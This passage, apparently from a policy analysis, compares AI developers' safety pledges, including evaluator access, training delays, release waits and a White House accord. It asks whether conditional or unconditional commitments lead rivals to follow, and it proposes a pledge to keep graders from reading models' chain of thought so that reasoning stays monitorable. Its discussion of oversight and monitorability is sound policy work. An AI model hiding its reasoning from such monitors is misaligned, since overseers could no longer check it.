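| Anthropic's evaluators, September | None | METR | Staff time, risk of leaks | OpenAI promised to match, and partly has |
| White House accord, September | None that binds | External auditors | Small | Six companies signed together |
| Anthropic's training delay, November | Its own safety standard | Mainly Anthropic | At least six weeks | None known |
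| Anthropic's 14-day wait, November | None | Mainly Anthropic | Perhaps a few days per model | None known |
| Waits of 60 to 90 days, proposed in November | A law that binds all frontier developers | A government agency | None | None known |

No conditional pledge described here has led a company to change what it does, and the only clear case of one company matching another followed an unconditional offer. A developer that wants its rivals to act therefore has some reason to go first. Going first gives rivals something definite to copy, and lets employees, customers and journalists see if they refuse.

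The comparison is unfair to conditional pledges, however, because companies take the easier steps unconditionally and attach conditions to the harder ones. Rivals would therefore find the unconditional steps easier to match anyway. Anthropic's delay is the first test of whether rivals will also copy a harder step, and it is too recent to judge. OpenAI has meanwhile released GPT-6.2 Astra, though it may have trained that model well before Anthropic's announcement. No company has yet made a conditional pledge with a participation threshold, a start date and an agreed way to check compliance, so nobody knows how rivals would respond to one.

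It is also hard to tell why OpenAI matched Anthropic on evaluators. Anthropic's June statement and the employees' letter may have made this easier by showing that senior people at rival companies shared a worry. But the break-in at Hugging Face came between those two events and had embarrassed OpenAI in particular. The company badly needed outsiders to vouch for its safety work, and might have invited them in even without Anthropic's example.

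### Pace, access and release, but not training methods

None of these pledges commits a developer to a particular way of training its models. Anthropic's delay changes when it trains its next model, and the 14-day wait restricts what a finished model may do. The evaluators' access and the accord's audits concern who may inspect a developer's work. Hassabis's standards body would examine models after training, shortly before release.

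OpenAI's November proposal comes closest to a pledge conditional on rivals doing the same. In it, OpenAI suggests that the criteria for passing the first capability threshold should focus on monitorability, which would be a promise about results rather than methods. OpenAI hasn't said what monitorability score would be enough or what it would do if its rivals ignored the standard.

A pledge on training methods could begin the way the evaluators did. Anthropic or OpenAI could announce that it keeps its graders from reading the chain of thought, ask its outside evaluators to confirm this, and invite other developers to do the same. This would probably require little sacrifice, and it would let developers practise checking one another before they tried to agree on something much harder, such as giving up looped architectures.
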